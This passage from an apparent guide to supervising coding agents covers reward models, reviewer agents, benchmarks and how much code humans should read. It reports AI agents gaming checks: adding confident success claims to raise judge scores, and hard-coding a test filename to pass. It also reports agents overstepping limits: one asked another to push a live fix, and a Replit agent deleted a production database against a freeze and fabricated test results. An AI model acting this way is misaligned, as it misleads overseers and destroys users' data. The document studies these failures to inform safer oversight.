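Here x is the request, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₀ is the rejected one. The function σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability that y₁ is the better answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 0, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training changes the model much more.

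Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss. A model trained this way can rank two attempts, but its scores don't show whether the better one is good enough to merge.

For code, tests can supply the labels. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, collected complete attempts by coding agents at bug-fixing tasks, including the commands and their output. They labelled each attempt by whether it passed tests that had failed before the fix. They then trained a language model to answer YES or NO when given a whole attempt, and calculated the score from the probabilities of the two answers:

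score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the reward model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Scoring an attempt doesn't require running tests, but the attempt has to fit in the reward model's context window. A window of 32,000 tokens was enough for only 12.5% of attempts, while 128,000 tokens was enough for 99.5%.

Code can pass its tests and still not be what the developer wanted. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a critic (another name for this kind of reward model) on what happened to agents' code in real projects. Their main measure was code survival, the share of an agent's lines that remain in the final merged diff. If an agent writes 100 lines and 80 remain, survival is 0.8.

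The researchers could calculate code survival for only about 4% of the 151,837 pieces of work in their data. To learn from the rest, they had a language model label 24 features in each, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user, and trained the critic to predict those too. Survival is also a weaker sign of quality in a team that reads little of its agents' code, because faulty code survives if nobody looks at it.

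### Training agents and choosing between attempts

In training, the scores change the agent itself. The agent attempts a task several times, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Shum and colleagues combined the reward model's score with the test results:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 1 + score |
| Finishes but fails the tests | score |
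| Doesn't finish | score − 0.5 |

Because the score lies between 0 and 1, an attempt that passes never earns less than one that fails. With this reward, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, compared with 51.8% with test results alone.

Shum and colleagues also found two reward models that were about equally good at picking the best attempt, but training with one of them collapsed. That model was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones, and its scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match the actual chance of success. Calibration also matters to a supervisor. If she accepts every change that scores above 0.9 without reviewing it, she needs to know whether 90% of those changes work or only 60%.

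A reward model can also rank finished work. The agent makes several attempts at one task, and the person sees only the highest-scoring one. Choosing among 32 attempts this way raised the success rates of two Qwen coding models from 51.6% to 62.0% and from 67.0% to 74.6%. *SWE-World* (2026) used a model that predicts a test report before giving its verdict, and raised the success rate from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight.

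Wang and colleagues report a larger gain, from 57.9% to 73.8% with eight attempts, but only on the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Ranking can't change the result on the other tasks, so the gain over all 500 tasks is about five percentage points.

These gains don't carry over reliably to other agents or other work. When Wang and colleagues trained a critic only on benchmark tasks, it ranked real work no better than chance. In about 69% of comparisons between code that survived and code that didn't, their best critic scored the surviving code higher. Another critic, trained without the 24 features, did better than random choice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse for Claude Opus 4.5.

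Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tried several reward models on two newer open models. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with eight attempts:

| Way of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands Rubrics, the critic from Wang and colleagues | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
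| CER, the method from Yao and colleagues | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

SWE-RM gained only about three points over random choice, and OpenHands Rubrics gained nothing. In CER, a language model writes new criteria for each task, using lessons from similar tasks, and cites evidence from the log for each score. CER also scores unfinished attempts and continues only the promising ones, so part of its advantage comes from steering attempts in progress. Teams should test a reward model on their current agents' attempts before relying on published gains.

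Ranking is of limited use when a developer gives each parallel session a different ticket, because each ticket has only one attempt. But for one hard ticket, she could run eight attempts and read only the top-ranked one. This takes about eight times as much computing but adds little to her reading.

Some methods avoid running complete attempts that nobody will use. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) considers several possible next actions only at the steps where the choice matters most. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small critic gives the agent feedback every five or ten steps.

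### Who sees the work, and who may merge it

| Checker | What it works from | Who gets the result | Can it merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The log of an attempt | Training software, or a program that ranks attempts | No |
| Reviewer agent | The diff, its description and usually the surrounding code | The agent that wrote the change, an orchestrator or the developer | Not with read-only access |
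| Orchestrator | The task list and other agents' reports | The developer | Only if its account has permission |

In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026) recommends one reviewer agent for every three or four agents that write code. The reviewer starts automatically whenever a coding agent finishes a task. It can run tests and security scans but can't edit files, and the lead agent sees only code that has passed. A person still reviews the pull request before merging it. Read-only access is sensible because if the reviewer fixed a fault, someone else would have to review the fix.

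Some orchestrators, such as Symphony, mainly assign tickets and restart stalled agents. Others decide what a person needs to see. Groth, the only person at his software company, uses project orchestrators of this second kind. Each one gives every bug fix or feature to an "owner" agent and builds nothing itself. A fresh agent reviews the owner's pull request, which merges "after review and clearance". Another orchestrator oversees the rest, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth one digest each morning.

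With this system, his app Backdrop had 478 pull requests merged in two weeks, and another app, Sensei, had 662 merged in five days. Spending five minutes on each of Sensei's would have taken 11 hours a day, so agents must have done most of the close reading. The number of merges doesn't show how many faults got through.

Déramond (2026), in *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents*, describes a similar system organised around his own review time. A "conductor" session paces the agents across about ten repositories and brings him one question at a time. This limits how fast work reaches him, whereas an orchestrator that only tries to keep agents busy would not.

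As with other risky actions, denying an orchestrator permission to merge is safer than telling it not to merge. GitHub can require approval from a particular person or group before a branch merges. This works only if the agents have their own accounts, because GitHub can't distinguish their approvals from the developer's if they use her login.

### How many faults reviewer agents find

A reviewer's recall is the share of faults it finds, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are right. A reviewer can raise its recall by flagging nearly everything, or its precision by mentioning only the most obvious faults. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes this trade-off and reports that engineers become less willing to use reviewers that produce many useless comments.

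The largest recent test is CRBugBench, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). A different team built FaithDetector. CRBugBench has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, and each pull request has a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewer gets the repository and the pull request's description, but no hint that there is a bug.

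Claude Opus 5 did best, naming the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so the best result today is probably higher.

Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of those. It found 64.2% of the other half, which people discovered only after the merge. The second figure is the better guide to what an agent adds to human review. According to the paper, people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is all of the first half plus 64.2% of the second.

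Results fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large company repositories, where the bugs more often required knowledge of code outside the diff. On the open-source tasks, reviewers also did worse on large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of file. Across the main models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

Other tests give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests in *CR-Bench-v2*, and the best found about a third of the known defects. Weaker models and simpler tools probably explain part of the difference from CRBugBench. Some of these systems made a single pass over the diff, whereas the CRBugBench reviewers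 could explore the repository and run code.

One of the nine, Google's Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments counted as useful, including sound suggestions about style or unrelated edge cases. A developer who judges a reviewer by whether its comments make sense could therefore keep using one that misses most defects.

False alarms are harder to measure because a pull request may contain real faults that nobody has recorded. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test that avoided this problem by using simulation to confirm which small hardware designs were correct. Twelve models each wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Application code depends on much more context than these designs, so the low miss rate may not carry over.

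### Filtering 100 changes

Suppose agents produce 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty. A reviewer agent catches eight of the faulty ones and wrongly flags nine of the others, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 8/17, or 47%. If the developer reads only the 17 flagged changes, she misses two faulty ones. At 15 minutes per change, her reading time falls from 25 hours to 4.25.

She could add a second reviewer that also catches 80% of faults. If its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, it catches 80% of the remaining two, which leaves 0.4 on average. If it has exactly the same blind spots, both faults still pass. In general:

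faults left = faults × (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

The table compares several reviewers. Each wrongly flags 10% of the correct changes, and "independent" means that the false alarms are independent too.

| Reviewers | Changes she reads | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One, catching 80% | 17 | 2 |
| Two, with independent errors | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| Two, with the same errors | 17 | 2 |
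| One, catching 64.2% | 15.4 | 3.6 |
| One, catching a third | 12.3 | 6.7 |

The independent reviewer gives her almost ten more changes to read and catches 1.6 more faults. A less capable reviewer gives her less to read, so a short list of warnings can look like good news when the reviewer is missing more faults. She can estimate how many it misses by running it on old pull requests whose bugs she already knows. Pereira and colleagues recommend such a test before a team starts using a reviewer.

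The example also assumes that she recognises every fault in the changes she reads. Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews from a language model. The reviews increased the number of minor issues they found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

Both benchmark teams would keep people in charge of important merges. Pereira and colleagues conclude that reviewer agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what merges. The CRBugBench team would let agents work unsupervised only on narrow changes where a fault would do little harm.

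### When reviewers miss the same fault

Two language models rarely make fully independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Using one of the best models to check another therefore gives less protection against errors than you would expect from their separate scores.

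In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested how well models could find 150 errors planted in 30 files (code modules, tutorials and talk scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. In one run, a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those that the Claude session had missed.

A Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session together found 85 errors, compared with 64 for two Claude sessions. However, two GPT-5.4 sessions did almost as well, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The study is small, and its automatic matching may have missed some correct findings.

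CRBugBench gives little reason to expect much from extra reviewers. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over the bugs found before and after the merge:

| Review | Bugs named in the first five comments | Cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| One review, with a request for more findings | 62.7% | $1.59 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 60.8% | $6.31 |
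| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by the same model, combined | 62.0% | $9.77 |

Asking one reviewer for a longer list of findings did slightly better than combining five reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. Asking for a longer list made almost no difference for Opus 5, which already reported more findings than the other models.

Reviewers can also share a mistake because they receive the same misleading information. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. A reviewer should therefore get the developer's original ticket and assess the code itself before reading the other agent's explanation.

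Adding reviewers won't help if the ticket is incomplete, because only somebody who knows what the developer wanted can find the fault. For example, if the retry ticket doesn't rule out skipping bad records, reviewers from three companies may all approve code that skips them.

The best remedy for shared errors is a different kind of check, such as running the program. Reviewers rarely do this; only 8% of their steps in CRBugBench ran any code. In one task, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built part of the project to show that a required file was missing from the output. Other models missed that bug. A team can ask its reviewer to reproduce suspected faults, and can run tests and static analysis (software that checks code against fixed rules) on every change, regardless of the reviewer's opinion.

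*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows that adding a different kind of model doesn't always add an independent check. It compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases. Passing doubtful cases from one to the other helped little.

### Confident reports and gamed tests

If a reward model scores attempts higher when they end with "everything works", training can teach the agent to write that more often. In their study of unfaithful reports, Yang and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges can rely on confident closing language. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of an agent's tools. In training, it learned to add assurances of success to that output, which raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate.

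Confidence alone doesn't always win over a judge. In one study, persuasive replies with no information about the task beat GPT-4's answers in less than 1% of comparisons. A confident claim is more likely to mislead a judge when the agent has done most of the work and the claim hides a missing part.

As a precaution, a team can remove the agent's final message before scoring. It can also score the same attempts with and without the message. If the scores differ much, the prose is affecting them. Giving test results more weight than the reward model's score, as Shum and colleagues did, limits the reward for a failed attempt with a confident message. FaithDetector or a similar checker could also be used to penalize claims that the log doesn't support.

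Tests can reward the wrong thing too. Suppose one test imports a file called `bad_record.csv` and expects the import to fail. An agent could pass it like this:

```python
def import_file(path):
    if path.endswith("bad_record.csv"):
        raise ImportFailed
    save_all(read_records(path))
```

All other files with a bad record still go through. Supervisors can fix this by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or change them, and by varying the file names and data.

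A reward model may flag the code above as suspicious, but an agent can learn to exploit a reward model too. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against using their critic's scores as the only measure of quality. Checking an agent's work with the same reward model used to train it is also risky, because training favours whatever that model overrates.

Using tests and a reward model together is safer than using either alone, partly because they often disagree. In the training experiments by Yao and colleagues, scores based on written criteria ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the tests only about 60% to 65% of the time.

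### What a reviewer should pass on

An orchestrator may reduce all this checking to one line in a morning digest, such as "Retries: reviewed, no problems." The developer can't tell from that line whether the reviewer ran the import or only read the diff. The line also leaves out any doubt the reviewer mentioned but the orchestrator considered minor.

A more useful verdict, with invented details, would be:

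```text
Verdict:    No fault found in commit 7d20a
Compared:   Code against the developer's ticket
Ran:        pytest tests/test_import.py: 13 passed
Not run:    An import of more than 200 records
Not read:   The billing script that reads the log
Doubt:      A crash during the final copy might leave
            half the records in the database
```

The developer can check the doubt in a few minutes because she knows what to look for.

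For a change to a help page, the orchestrator can keep these details behind a link, but for a database migration, it should send the reviewer's findings to the developer in full. If one reviewer approves a change and another objects, she needs to see that too, because a digest that reports only the final approval omits the best clue about where to look.

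## How much of the agents' code must a person still read?

A reviewer agent can flag code for a supervisor to check, but she still has to decide which diffs to read herself. The share she needs to read varies by project. She should read changes where a fault would do serious damage or be hard to undo, and enough of the rest to be able to explain and repair the system. The team can merge other changes unread if it has good tests and can quickly restore the previous version.

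The evidence for this is uneven. It consists of interviews, small experiments on understanding, and figures on speed and defects that mostly come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

### What 17 developers did

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and published the results the following June. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Thirteen participants had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. They described four forms of oversight:

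| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | Many still felt they had little control over the agent |
| Planning with the agent | Drafted a plan, split up the task, sometimes wrote a key piece of code | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs, stopped agents that ran unusually long | Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable |
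| Review afterwards | Read diffs, ran tests, asked other models | The code felt like somebody else's, and every fix meant reviewing it again |

Participants rarely monitored agents live, and most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

Participants therefore relied heavily on reviewing the code afterwards, more closely for some tasks than for others. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

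### Four shortcuts in review

Participants also used four shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues consider necessary given the amount of work. Each saves time but can let a serious fault through.

Take the import program again, which must save nothing if an import fails. To avoid the timeout on large imports, the agent saves the records in batches:

```python
def import_records(records):
    for batch in batches(records, 1000):
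        save(batch)
        db.commit()      # this batch is now permanent
```

Five participants treated a good plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. Here, under the approved plan, the program would undo the whole import after a failure. The agent departed from the plan only when it hit the timeout, so rereading the plan would not reveal the problem.

Participants also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If the test for failed imports uses 200 records, they all fit in one batch, so the program stops before it commits anything and the test passes. In a real import, if record 30,500 can't be saved, the first 30,000 stay in the database. A test can catch this fault only if it has at least one complete batch before the bad record.

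Another shortcut was to skim. One participant looked over the method signatures (the functions' names and inputs) before pushing code. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but the fault in this example is that one line is inside a loop. The signature is unchanged, and a summary that mentions "batches of 1,000" sounds like a performance improvement.

Participants also tended to trust agents when working in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

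Suppose the agent now empties the live table with the command `TRUNCATE` and copies in the new records, all in one transaction. In PostgreSQL, undoing the transaction restores the old records. In MySQL, `TRUNCATE` can't be undone, so if the copy fails, the old records are gone. A developer who knows only PostgreSQL could read every line and still approve the code. She needs to test a failed import on the database system the product uses, or ask someone who knows that system.

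Combining several shortcuts doesn't necessarily help, since checking the plan, running the tests and skimming the code all miss the batch fault. It is safer to use shortcuts to choose which code to read closely than to use them to justify reading none.

### What reading teaches

One of the 17 developers wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, but first spent quite a while working out the agent's code. The developer didn't know the code well enough to change it, though nothing was wrong with it.

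People who know a system can explain it to others, repair it when an agent can't, and adapt it when plans change. For example, a customer might ask for failed imports to resume where they stopped. A developer who knows the import code can point out that this requires keeping partial imports, which a current rule forbids. One who doesn't may pass the request to an agent without noticing the conflict.

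Teams used to gain much of this knowledge by reviewing one another's code. Osmani describes this learning as a side effect of senior engineers being able to read code faster than juniors could write it. In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer regrets that their team now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge, because reviews had been a good way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system.

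*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a model by Storey that separates technical debt, which is in the code, from cognitive debt and intent debt. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is the loss of recorded goals and reasons. Handoff records and good tickets can reduce intent debt, but they don't give anyone an understanding of the code.

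Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly accepted working code under deadline pressure before anyone could explain it or safely change it. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said. When nobody understood a bug, some gave it back to an agent and relied on existing tests to check the repair. That may work for most bugs, but if the agent fails, somebody has to learn the code while the product is broken.

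### Experiments on lost understanding

Three experiments from 2026 measured what people understood after AI had written some or all of their code:

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | AI chat assistant or no AI | Quiz score of 50% with AI, 67% without |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 computer science students | Agent that edits code or chatbot that gives short examples | Much lower comprehension with the agent |
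| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Their own code or code they generated | 11% more planted faults found in their own code, 20% faster |

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had not used before. Some had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. They finished about two minutes sooner on average than those without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and then did worse on a quiz about the library.

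The largest gap was on debugging questions. This matters for supervisors, who have to work out what is wrong with code they didn't write.

According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Two who had it generate code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%, and took four and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the questions may not have caused the higher scores. The trial tested how well people learned a new library, which isn't the same as knowing a system they are responsible for.

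In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had students build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses, then answer questions about what their code contained and how it worked. Some students used an agent that edited their files and showed each edit as a diff. The others used a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

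The agent's users built better games but understood them much less. When they then had to add features with only the chatbot's help, they did little better than the other group, despite starting from better code. They did worse after the researchers adjusted for this advantage. Among the agent's users, those who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a smaller effect. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in both, such as a number off by one, without having warned participants about this test. Only 36% of participants felt they understood the method they had written by hand better. Comprehension was significantly lower among those who relied heavily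 on the assistant and engaged little with the task.

Oertel and colleagues also cite two smaller studies with less clear results. In one, with 21 people, working with AI made no major difference to comprehension. In the other, with 15, GitHub Copilot improved people's performance but not their understanding of the codebase, though those who often checked its work tended to understand more.

These experiments suggest that people lose some understanding of code when they stop writing it themselves. None compared people who read every line with people who read none, so they don't show how much understanding reading would restore. In the student experiment, those who used the agent could inspect each diff, so having diffs available isn't enough to prevent the loss. The experiments were also short and didn't involve several parallel sessions, so a supervisor who returns after a month to code from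 three agents may understand much less of it than these participants did of theirs.

### Three positions on reading code

Developers disagree about how much to read partly because they make different assumptions:

| Position | Tests | Cost of failure | Later maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every line | Miss faults that a person would notice | High, or hard to estimate beforehand | People will have to explain and change the code |
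| Read according to risk | Good enough for low-risk changes | Somebody can estimate it before reading closely | People must know the critical parts |
| Judge behaviour only | Cover everything that matters | Low, or the team catches failures before release | Agents do it, using specifications and tests |

The case for reading every line is strongest in an old system that other teams depend on. Many of its requirements exist only in people's memories, so no test covers them. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that coworkers make decisions based on the developer's knowledge of the code. If nobody has read the code, those decisions are based on guesses. Reading every line also limits agents' output to what people can absorb, which encourages small changes.

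Its weakness is that people may approve code without reading it properly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that people skim many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Anthropic was announcing a product that reviews code, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the capacity formula also suggests that the problem exists. If a team requires people to read everything but gives them no time to do it, its records will show reviews that nobody really did.

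Who reads the code also matters. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* points out that a developer who defined the task and directed the agent must judge her own assumptions when she reviews the result. For example, if she forgot that a billing script reads the import log, she is likely to forget it again during review. A colleague needs longer to understand the change but may remember the script.

People can prevent the most harm by reading the riskiest changes most closely. A team can require approval for changes to payment code and let an agent fix a spelling mistake on a help page without it. But the team has to judge the risk correctly before anyone reads the change closely. A new wording for one log message looks harmless in the diff, but it may break a billing script that relies on the old wording. A list of the files and formats that other programs depend on would help a classifier catch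 this.

A team can test its judgement about which changes to merge unread by having people read a random sample of those changes. If 2% of them are faulty and the reader recognises every fault, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of revealing at least one faulty change (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 149. Sampling can show that the classifier is too lenient, but it won't reliably find every faulty change.

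### Judging software only by its behaviour

In what developers call a software factory, nobody writes or reads the code. The best-known example is a team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to servers and databases. Willison wrote in February 2026 that the team tests its products with written scenarios that describe what a user does and what the user should get. The team keeps the scenarios outside the codebase so that agents can't tailor the code to them, and runs them against simulated copies of services such as Slack and Jira.

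The best argument for this approach is that users experience what a program does, not how its code looks. Running a program thousands of times can reveal faults that a tired reader would miss. If agents also do the maintenance, they can rebuild a confusing part from its specification. One of the 17 developers thought a team could treat code as a black box if people took full responsibility for the tests.

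It is hard to write tests that are good enough for this. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) describes a fault that let one user read another's files by using encoded slashes in a file path. A test scenario in which people open only their own files would still pass, so somebody has to think of the attack or inspect the code that handles paths. StrongDM promotes its method publicly, so its account isn't a neutral assessment.

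Most teams also have to work in an existing codebase, where people and agents both make changes and much of the expected behaviour was never written down. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, compares these teams to self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers, which is harder than having the road to themselves.

A port, which rewrites a program in another language, suits this approach much better because the old version shows what the new one should do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes supervising Claude as it ported Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript, from the Zig language to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

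He can't have read all of it closely in that time. If the Rust version is about as long as the original, reading it would take 446 hours at 20 lines a minute, or 223 hours at 40. Even at the faster speed, he would have had to read for more than 20 hours a day.

The port is strong evidence that one person can direct a very large change without reading most of it. It is weaker evidence about new features, which have no earlier version to check against. Sumner also isn't neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

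### Who reviews 30,000 changes a day?

Anthropic (2026) reports that its staff and agents merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure is closer to a peak than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic also moved to a new review system over the summer, so part of the rise could come from splitting work into smaller changes.

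Even so, nobody could keep up by reading everything. At five minutes per change, reading 2,500 changes would take 26 people an eight-hour day, and reading the peak day's changes would take 317 people.

Agents do most of the reading. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that several agents with narrow tasks check each pull request, and that the company keeps human review for regulated or critical code. It logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton doesn't give the share of changes that a person reads.

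He does give an example of why human approval still matters. After a model upgrade, an agent that was allowed only to investigate incidents messaged an agent that could change the code and asked it to push a fix to the live service. A person stopped the change at review.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change to the team's own repository needs zero, one or two human approvers. This repository is separate from the one with 30,000 merges a day. Some paths always need a person, including paddo's examples of billing and the program's automatic updater. Anthropic described approval as "still a human call" when it announced its code reviewer, but the team now lets some changes through without human approval.

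From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert (undo after merging) fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, a team that had reverted 50 of 1,000 merged pull requests would revert 60 of 2,000 if its revert rate fell by 40%.

Reverts also count only the faults that somebody noticed and fixed by reverting the code. The team tries new features on Anthropic's staff before releasing them gradually, so it can catch faults that customers would find first at another company. Anthropic sells both the coding agent and the reviewer, so it benefits if other companies copy the process.

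Nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The same was true of many large handwritten programs, but somebody usually knew each part. The revert rate doesn't show whether somebody still knows each part of Claude Code.

### Review queues and defects elsewhere

Data from other companies are less favourable. Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a product for measuring engineering work. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about their paper, firms wrote about 30% more lines of code after adopting agents but didn't complete significantly more tasks.

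Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests were no larger. This suggests that the drafts were worse, in which case adding reviewers wouldn't fix the cause. But some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, and agents couldn't be assigned to firms at random.

Other reviewers seem to have become less demanding. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers saw a growing number of AI-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, they left 22% fewer comments, and pull requests waited more than three times as long. The longer waits suggest that reviewers were short of time, though better code could explain the higher approval rate and fewer comments. Buenahora works for Cortex, which sells software to engineering teams.

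Faros AI, which also sells measurement tools, reported a similar strain in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs per developer. These figures predate most current agents.

In October 2026, a survey for Undo found that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Undo sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, so it benefits from this result. The finding is consistent with the experiments on understanding, but a survey of opinions can't show how much of the extra debugging came from unread code.

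Some companies report that they merged more without such problems. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes roughly doubling merges on its busiest weekdays without lowering its standards. Honeycomb sells software for monitoring live systems, and such monitoring is one of the safeguards a team needs if it reads less code. Clinton cites Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Since most of its pull requests aren't approved automatically, this is an example of reading according to risk.

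DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, offers one explanation for the mixed results, which is that AI amplifies how well or badly an organisation already works. In its 2025 survey, greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable delivery. A team with good tests and quick rollback can more safely leave code unread than a team that hears about faults from its customers. None of these sources compares similar changes with and without human review, so they can't show how many defects reading the code prevents.

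### What to read in the five tickets

For the five tickets in the earlier plan, a developer could divide her reading as follows.

She should read all the code for import retries. A mistake there can corrupt data, and the next ticket depends on that code. She should also read what the retry tests check, because she will rely on them whenever an agent changes the import again.

In the code for a CSV export of support tickets, the most important lines are those that choose which tickets a user may download, since a mistake could expose another customer's data. The supervisor can check the column order by opening an exported file.

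For the pagination fix, she can try the first page, the last page and a list that exactly fills one page, then read the few lines that calculate the page boundaries.

The message for an empty list needs only a look at the screen, unless the diff also changes something else.

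## What has happened when people lost track?

The published cases range from a developer who couldn't find a feature for a while to an agent that broke into a government website weeks before its owner noticed. Most of the serious cases involved a single agent with too much access, so they are weaker evidence about the dangers of running several agents than someone reading the headlines would think.

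### A lost feature

In February, Willison (2026) joked that he had reached the stage of "parallel agent psychosis" after losing a whole feature. He knew he'd had it the day before but couldn't find the branch, worktree, cloud machine or other copy of the code that contained it.

It turned out that he had been working with an agent on a prototype in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files that many computers empty when they restart. His computer had crashed and restarted, and the code was gone. But Claude Code had kept its session logs in a different folder and could rebuild the feature from them.

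The only damage he mentions is the temporary loss of the code. If he had pushed a commit to a repository, the code would have survived the crash. A task card with the folder's location would have saved him the search, though by then the folder no longer held the code.

*The worktree that ate my novel* (kody-w, 2026) describes a similar case with a worse outcome. Seven agents had written six books in parallel, and 100,000 words of that text disappeared along with a worktree. Two hours earlier, in the same session, kody-w had written a rule that would have prevented the loss. This is a personal account without outside confirmation.

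### Replit deletes a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds applications from a person's instructions. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he spent nine days having the agent build the visible part of an application for business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code and believed nothing would change until he lifted the freeze.

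When Lemkin came back, the agent had erased the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When he questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had also made up data and test results.

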